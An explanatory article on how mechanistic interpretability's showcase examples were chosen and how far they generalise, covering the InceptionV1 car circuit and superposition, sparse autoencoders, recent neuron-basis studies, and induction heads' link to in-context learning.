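# Showcase examples in mechanistic interpretability: how they were chosen and how far they generalise

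## What mechanistic interpretability studies and what a showcase example is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by finding the internal parts responsible and describing what each one does. This research is needed because nobody writes those parts by hand. Developers design a training process that sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda compares the research to recovering source code from a compiled program.

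Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, guess the function of each part, and test the guess. By their standard, someone who understands a network should be able to use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They thought the field still had a long way to go. It did have a few worked examples, in which researchers had explained one narrow behaviour in detail, and much of what people in the field believe about networks in general comes from these.

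### From a sentence to a score for the next word

Most of the examples concern transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. Given the text "The Colosseum is in", a language model should continue with "Rome".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Different models cut text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, while GPT-3 has 96.

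Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. One part of the model affects a later part by adding something that the later part reads. After the last layer, the vector at "in" is therefore its starting vector plus everything that any part of the model added.

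Attention heads and neurons add to the vector. An attention head moves information between positions. At the position of "in", a head divides its attention among that position and all earlier ones, in shares that sum to one. It then copies over a transformed version of what each of those positions holds, in proportion to its share. One group of the head's weights determines where it attends, and a separate group determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Neurons sit in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the strength of its response.

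A model could plausibly process the Colosseum sentence in three steps: heads gather the fragments of the name, MLP neurons at that position add facts about the building, and later heads carry its location to "in". The field tries to settle questions such as whether a given model really works this way.

At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a table called the unembedding matrix and gets one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Since every part contributes by addition, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the scores as a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step):

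logits = (starting vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs) × unembedding matrix

The sum shows how much each head adds directly to the score of "Rome". It doesn't include indirect effects, where a head affects the score through what it passes to other parts of the model, so researchers need experiments to measure those.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this part of the image contains a curve" or "this token completes the name of a landmark". Nanda acknowledges in his glossary that the term is fuzzy. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed a more specific definition in *Zoom In*, an essay that set the agenda for much of the later work. They proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's neuron activations. A direction may line up with a single neuron, which then detects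 only that feature, such as a curve, but often it does not. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they described one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) and many later studies of language models use a coarser definition, in which a circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. Finding a circuit in this second sense takes less understanding, because an attention head doesn't come with a meaning attached as a feature does. A researcher who has listed the heads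 that matter for "Rome" still has to work out what each head does.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

Ablation means switching off a part of a model to see what changes. The crude version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on receiving roughly the usual amount. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Suppose a head's output encodes which landmark a sentence mentions. Replacing its output on "The Colosseum is in" with its average over many landmark sentences preserves the information that there is a landmark, but removes the information about which one.

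Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a part's output with the output the same part gave on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the Colosseum sentence. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the corresponding saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues took the state of the residual stream at the token "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" after layer 20 and put it into the same layer of a run on the Colosseum sentence. The model answered "Paris".

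The choice of the second sentence determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. The Louvre sentence reveals the parts that handle the landmark's identity. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would reveal the parts that track the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would reveal the parts that select which fact about the building to retrieve. A part that handles something both sentences share, such as that the answer should be a place, shows no effect, however important it is to the model's answer.

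The direction of patching also affects what is being tested. Patching from a run that gives the right answer into a run that doesn't tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply "Rome" by itself, disrupting one of them changes little, and a researcher who ran only the test for necessity would conclude that neither matters.

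Researchers often measure such effects with the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one (here, "Rome" minus "Paris"). A difference of 3 makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris". The measure is useful because it isolates the choice between the two cities, but it leaves out all other words, so the difference could be large even if the model gave "the" the highest probability.

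Faithfulness applies these tools to a whole circuit. Ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains, and compare it with the full model on a chosen measure. With the logit difference as the measure, as Wang and colleagues had it, the calculation is:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) ÷ (logit difference of the full model)

If the full model scores "Rome" above "Paris" by 4 and the circuit alone does so by 3, the circuit is 75% faithful. Faithfulness can exceed 100%, because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that reduce the right answer's lead.

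The percentage a circuit scores depends partly on how it is tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including the size of the parts, the replacement value and the token positions affected. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. These choices change what a circuit has to do to pass. If the replacement values come from other landmark sentences, the ablated parts still supply the information that the answer is a city, so the circuit only has to supply which city. If the replacement value is zero, the circuit has to supply both.

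Researchers always find a circuit using a set of inputs, a model and a method that they chose. "The circuit for locating landmarks" is shorthand for the claim that specific heads in one model account for a measured amount of the logit difference on a given set of sentences, when researchers replace everything else with particular values.

### What makes an example a showcase

The field has relied on a few such findings rather than a catalogue of hundreds. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as having advanced largely through detailed case studies, and singles out the work of Wang and colleagues on GPT-2 small as a landmark.

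A showcase example is a worked demonstration that people teach to newcomers, reuse to test new tools, and cite as proof that networks can be understood. The GPT-2 small circuit is used in all three ways. Nanda's glossary lists it among the well-understood circuits a beginner should know. Mueller and colleagues (2025) made its task one of the standard tests in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses, two of them on that same task, to test whether an AI agent could do this kind of research. They found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could recite heads from the GPT-2 small circuit by layer and number, with their functions, before running any experiments. Other examples are better established in teaching than in testing. For example, *Grokking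 Modular Addition*, a learner's public notebook, draws on a section about modular arithmetic in ARENA, a training course for people entering the field.

Five examples have carried most of the weight:

- In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced how the network assembles a car detector from windows and wheels, and then spreads the car feature across neurons that mainly respond to dogs.
- Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in very small transformers without MLPs: attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, which researchers later proposed as the main source of in-context learning, a model's improvement at a task from material in its prompt.
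- Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had fully reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where sums wrap around at a fixed number.
- Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
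- Researchers at Anthropic traced two-hop recall in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by way of an internal representation of Texas.

For each showcase example, we can ask how the researchers chose the behaviour and the model, what they and their readers concluded from it, and which of those conclusions held up. The first question bears on the others, since a behaviour that someone chose because it looked tractable is weak evidence about the behaviours they passed over.

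### Four senses of "generalises"

Whether a conclusion held up depends on how broadly it was meant to apply. People use "generalises" in at least four senses, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

In the most modest sense, a finding generalises if it holds for other inputs for the same task. Heads that matter for "The Colosseum is in" may not matter for "To visit the Colosseum, book a flight to". Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching results don't show how the model behaves outside the set of prompts used. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, while Mueller and colleagues used 43 for the same task. A finding can also fail to hold consistently on familiar prompts. When Haklay and colleagues re-examined a published circuit for tracking which object is in which box, they found several heads that did not consistently behave as labelled.

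A finding may also carry over to other models. Olah and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. It was one of their three founding claims, and they called it speculative. In his glossary, Nanda accepts that models with similar designs and training may converge on similar solutions, but he thinks it is probably false that a limited family of circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn.

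Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. The number of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 6 of layer 9 to do the same job in every model. Trott proposes comparing circuits by what they do, when they appear in training, where they sit in the stack of layers, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight space they occupy. To try this out, Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads emerged at about the same stage, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training text, but their position varied considerably more. Trott measured where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do for the model. So a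 finding can generalise in one respect but not another, even between near-identical models. The gap may be wider between different architectures. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a 370-million-parameter Mamba model, which is not a transformer, also solves the IOI task, but does so by shifting each name one position forward and performing the key computation in a single layer.

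A separate question is whether a component keeps its role when the same model performs a different task. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in their IOI circuit, which is some evidence that components are reused across tasks. But the heads had an unexpected role there, helping to signal that a name had already appeared, and Wang and colleagues concluded that a component's main function does not always fully describe what it does. Haklay and colleagues report a less encouraging result for a head that an earlier study of the IOI task in a Pythia model had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 samples of general text, that head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

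Finally, a finding may not hold under a different method, even when the model, task and prompts stay the same. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied how they corrupted the input and how they scored the effect in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could lead to different interpretability results. Miller and colleagues re-scored published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and found that the scores also depended on the researchers' choices, even though the network and circuit stayed the same.

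## A car detector spread across dog neurons: the example behind superposition

The oldest of the five examples comes from InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Olah and colleagues took most of their worked examples from this network and used them to argue that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect features into circuits, and that both recur across models, which they called universality. They deliberately stated these three claims in a strong form, following the precedent of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

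The evidence in "Zoom In" varied a lot from one example to the next. For curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at one angle, the paper gave seven lines of evidence. These included generating images that excited the neurons as strongly as possible, rotating photographs and watching the response pass from one neuron to the next, and setting weights by hand that largely reproduced the neurons' behaviour. For universality, the paper gave evidence it described as anecdotal, such as curve detectors turning up in three other image classifiers. For the car circuit, it gave a diagram and a few short paragraphs.

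### The car circuit

The circuit starts with a neuron in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer. The neuron processes one patch of the image at a time, and its weights depend on where in the patch an earlier feature appears. Window detectors excite it from the top of the patch and wheel detectors from the bottom, while a car-body detector adds to the response. The neuron therefore responds most when windows sit above wheels.

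Surprisingly, Olah and colleagues found that the car neuron fed into a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. They found no second dedicated car detector in that layer.

Researchers already knew that InceptionV1 had polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cats and cars. They had ruled out a subtle property shared by cats and cars as the explanation, because the images that excited the neuron most contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons are a serious problem for tracing circuits because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

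The car circuit seemed to explain where polysemantic neurons come from. InceptionV1 had a clean car neuron before it mixed cars with dogs, so the mixing didn't seem to be simply a failure to learn to separate them. Olah and colleagues concluded that it was "in some sense, deliberate" and named it superposition. On their account, it saves neurons. The car doesn't need a neuron of its own because few photographs contain both a car and a dog, so a later layer can still distinguish the two.

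This account requires a later layer to recover the car, but "Zoom In" gives no example of a layer that does. The paper also lists superposition among the patterns seen "over and over" in InceptionV1 and other models, although the car circuit is the only case of it presented there.

### Three features in two dimensions

The geometry behind the idea is sound, and a small example is enough to show it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network needs to keep track of three features: car, dog and boat. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

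car = (1, 0)
dog = (−0.5, 0.87)
boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are the activations of the first and second neurons, in that order. Both neurons are now polysemantic, since each one's activation changes with more than one feature.

The network stores an image by adding up the directions of the features in it. A later neuron reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, which means multiplying their first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together, and adding the results. The neuron then applies the common ReLU function, which replaces any negative result with zero.

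For an image of a car alone, the stored vector is (1, 0). The readings are 1 for car, −0.5 for dog and −0.5 for boat, and the ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. Two neurons can therefore store three features without error when only one is present. An image with a car and a dog gives (0.5, 0.87), and the later neurons' readings for car and dog are each at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0.

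Overlapping the three features helps only if they are rare enough. The obvious alternative is to give car and dog a neuron each and ignore boats. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, ignoring boats gives an average squared error of p, while overlapping all three gives 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Overlapping therefore has about a thirteenth of the error at p = 5%, but slightly more error at p = 50%.

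In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks on this kind of trade-off. A network of this type squeezes a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

rebuilt x = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights whose columns are the features' directions, and b is a list of offsets. The example above has this form with b set to zero, but in the toy models, training picks the directions. Elhage and colleagues found that training often arranged the directions in regular shapes, including the triangle above, opposite pairs, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Whether a feature ended up in superposition changed abruptly as conditions varied, which they compared to a phase change. They also showed that a network can do some kinds of computation on overlapping features.

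The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. Larger networks have far more room for extra features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

Elhage and colleagues deliberately chose more features than dimensions for these experiments and made the features rare. Their results show what training does to a small network under those conditions. They said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

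### Tools for undoing superposition

If real networks do overlap their features, a researcher who studies neurons one at a time is looking at the wrong units, and has to recover the features' directions first. Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, started from this position, describing the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It has many more units than the layer it studies has neurons. Training pushes it to reproduce the layer's activations while using few units at a time:

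loss = squared reconstruction error + penalty × sum of unit activations

In the car, dog and boat example, the autoencoder's only input would be pairs of numbers. If the features are rare, most nonzero pairs lie along one of three lines running out from the centre, and assigning one unit to each line gives the lowest training loss. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and extracted more than 4,000 features.

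Sparse autoencoders became a standard tool, and much of the field began to treat superposition as normal in neural networks. Research on toy models and autoencoders did not test the original interpretation of the car circuit.

### A second look at the car circuit

Nick Cammarata, who found the car circuit with Olah in 2019 and co-wrote the 2020 essay, now thinks they misread the circuit. He makes his case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire.

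In the two-neuron example, a feature counts as stored because some later neuron has the right weights to read it back. Cammarata's main objection is that the car has no such neuron. Its weights would have to pick out the particular combination of dog neurons that carries the car, and he writes that "nothing reads that combination". He now regards the spread as ordinary generalisation and composition. If he is right, the network wasn't keeping the car in the dog neurons for later use, and this example doesn't support the claim that it was saving space.

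He also says that this was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and that he knows of no published second case. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the pattern appeared repeatedly. The fact that the car signal spread to dog neurons in particular may not mean much. More than a hundred ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so InceptionV1 has many dog neurons, and a signal that spread more or less at random would often reach them.

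InceptionV1's last layer had almost no neurons that researchers could easily interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the architecture. When he retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, the small versions should have combined more unrelated things. He reports that they instead used coarser categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split up.

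But the retrained networks differ from the original, so good behaviour in them can't establish what the original was doing. To investigate that, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He found that they grew into neighbouring concepts, which he calls recursive generalization. In his clearest example, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

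He extends the argument to language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. Earlier results were far worse by his account, with the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study scoring 0 out of 14 for interpretability. He also says that an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

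Newer models and better tools explain part of that gap, but the standard may also explain some of it. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single thing. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the number as precise.

### What neurons do in language models

Other researchers have tested parts of this with methods that depend less on one person's judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. If so, the autoencoder is not needed to get a short list of relevant parts, which was one reason for using it.

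Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a second model could tell random text from passages that made the neuron fire with 95% accuracy. The paper's conclusions are more cautious than the essay's title. Most neurons have one dominant role, but some are genuinely polysemantic, and the descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly.

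In late November 2026, Anthropic published its own re-examination, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which took up three standard objections to studying neurons: they fire on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had studied what makes a neuron fire. They read each neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

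One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it matters to ask what a neuron adds as well as when it fires. It fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by these inputs, it looks as incoherent as the cat-and-car neuron, but in both cases it adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

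On the first objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the second, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The third objection was partly right, because it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

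The first finding is compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated things, because it applies a different test. For some purposes the old test is still the right one. Someone who wants to know whether a model is representing hacking or scripture can't tell from the "John" neuron alone.

### Objections to the new view

The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group on the forum LessWrong. The group pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model, and ran a similar test on 23 open models. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number kept rose from about 14,000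 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, though in one of them only 1.4-fold.

Even the lowest of those shares is well above the 7.8% Goodfire kept. Part of the difference comes from what Goodfire counted. Its test left alone one expert that processes every token, and inneratom-ai calculate that, with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, they found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. They haven't checked this in Goodfire's model and say it may not hold there.

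These results concern how long an explanation has to be. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had one clear job, a full account of one token would still be far too long for a person to read. inneratom-ai have announced a test of the 90% estimate itself but not yet published it.

Another LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire had used. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The post proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It reports no experiments, but the question is fair, because a neuron's role may be different on unfamiliar text.

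### What falls and what stands

The original interpretation of the car circuit now has little support. It was based on one diagram, it required a later part of the network to pick out the car signal from the dog neurons, which nobody has shown, and one of the circuit's two discoverers has withdrawn the interpretation. The broader belief that most neurons in a large network are uninterpretable mixtures also looks doubtful, at least for recent models and strong activations.

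The mathematics of the toy models still holds. Three feature directions can fit in a plane, and the overlap is useful when features are rare. But researchers should now expect to find this overlap in different places.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons. Superposition requires more features than dimensions. If two neurons store two features along the diagonals, with car at (0.71, 0.71) and dog at (0.71, −0.71), both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because two dimensions are enough for two features. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, when neurons that each represent a single feature write into a residual stream with fewer dimensions than features. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so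 the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another.

Linsefors (2026) defends this combination in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), but their main concern was a problem that would remain even if no unit were polysemantic. In the two-neuron example, a part that reads for "dog" picks up −0.5 whenever a car is present, although that connection serves no purpose. In a real model, a researcher who reads the weights can mistake many such accidental connections for part of a circuit. Turner and colleagues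 trained a one-layer transformer to identify them.

Both the toy models and sparse autoencoders also assume that features are directions, which was part of the first claim in the 2020 essay. On that assumption, adding twice as much of the "car" vector should represent "car" more strongly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how much of it he added. He also trained pairs of vectors that each produced one task alone and an unrelated task when added together. These results show that a direction need not have one fixed meaning, even in a model whose individual neurons are easy to describe. But Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that features usually do.

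## Induction heads and the explanation of in-context learning

Induction heads have had a more mixed history than the car circuit. Researchers keep finding them in language models of many sizes, and the account of how they work has held up well. The broader claim that they are the main source of in-context learning has held up much less well, at least as most people use the term "in-context learning".

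### How an induction head works

Suppose that token A is followed by B in a text, and that A later appears again:

A B ... A

When a token appears again in a text, an induction head raises the score of the token that followed it earlier. If the text has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, for instance, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

To do this, the head has to attend to B, even though the token that matches the current one is one position earlier. Attention is determined by comparing vectors. The current position supplies a query, every position up to that point supplies a key, and the head attends most where a key matches the query. B's vector initially contains information only about B, not about the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before, which adds "preceded by A" to the residual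 stream at B. At the second A, the induction head's query matches this added information, so the head attends to B and copies it.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't have it. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models without MLPs rely on fixed statistics instead. Such a model raises the score of one particular token when a second appeared earlier and a third is the current token. Training has to store each such combination in the weights. The induction rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model has never seen together.

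### Why the discovery came from such small models

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers to understand the simplest possible models first and work upwards. They left out MLPs partly because they had made much less progress understanding them, which they called a major weakness of the work. Without MLPs, they could rewrite a model's whole calculation as a sum of paths from input tokens to output scores, and read the effect of each path from the weights.

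In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, only one first-layer head, a previous-token head, had much influence on where the second-layer heads attended. The heads it influenced were the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues then gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

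The weights also had the form the explanation requires. One set mostly matched each token with itself, and the other mostly raised the score of whichever token the head attended to. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this evidence was circular, since they had first noticed these heads through their strong connection to the previous-token head. But a strong connection could have served any purpose, so choosing heads this way did not guarantee that their weights would match and copy tokens.

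### From copying to in-context learning

The claim about in-context learning came a few months later. Chris Olah noticed a bump in the training curve of a two-layer model, looked for the predictions that changed most across it, and connected it to in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for the same change in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. The six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team trained each model once.

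They measured in-context learning by how much easier a text becomes to predict as it goes on:

in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a token, so a more negative score means more in-context learning. Early in training, the gap between the two positions was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their gap did not jump.

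Individual predictions were consistent with this explanation. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing later occurrences of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This coincidence in time was the first of six arguments. Olsson and colleagues also intervened on it by changing the architecture, so that each position's key included some of the key before it:

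new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. The change performs the function of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The strongest argument came from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning, as measured by the score, disappeared. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, but none on the full-scale models, because that would have required too much computation.

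For larger models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" offered examples. Several heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model was translating. Another worked on lines of words that each followed one of four templates, with a numbered label for each template. On reaching "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which followed the same template, rather than to "grey bird", which shared a word. It gave about 65% of its attention to correct positions on a range of similar problems.

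The two remaining arguments were more theoretical. The first was that the mechanism could plausibly work on similar meanings as well as identical tokens, if earlier layers supplied the right information. The second was that small and large models looked similar on every measure, so the simplest assumption was that they worked the same way.

### How strong the authors thought the evidence was

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, separating the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they account for most of it. Their summary gives the best argument available in each case:

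| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also offered a rival explanation, that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then form alongside other combinations, which in a large model might contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The researchers couldn't settle this for the full-scale models because they had only about 15 snapshots of each from training. They added that their case was stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training, because the mechanism could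 change later while the score stayed the same.

Later papers tended to lose these distinctions. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites Olsson and colleagues among studies that "demonstrated the causal relationships" between induction heads and in-context learning. It calls for more ablations and notes that the theory fully explains only models with two attention layers, but it doesn't distinguish between causing some in-context learning and causing most of it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, report that researchers had widely come to consider induction heads the primary driver. They also understate the scope of the original work, describing it as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers.

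### Two things called in-context learning

The more serious confusion was over what induction heads were supposed to explain. Most researchers use "in-context learning" for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues knew of this usage but used the term for the fall in a model's loss from earlier to later tokens in a text, because this definition was more general and didn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the two to be correlated on average.

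In their own results, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same in-context learning score after the phase change. They called this strange, and found that the large model gained its advantage in prediction at the beginning of the text, mostly in the first ten tokens. But large models are far better than tiny ones at learning tasks from examples, so a score that is nearly the same for both probably misses much of that ability.

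In the Cairo example, "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt, so a head that copies tokens from the prompt can't supply it. Something in the model has to represent the task of naming the capital.

### Function vector heads

Two research groups had already found attention heads that seem to do this. Take a prompt that teaches antonyms, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and shuffle its answers so that the examples no longer show the task. Then replace one head's output with its average output on proper antonym prompts. If "small" becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task. The combined output of such heads is called a function vector, because adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. A head's score is:

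function vector score = probability of the right answer with the head's output replaced − probability without the replacement

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both measures and took the top 2% on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still related, since the top function vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

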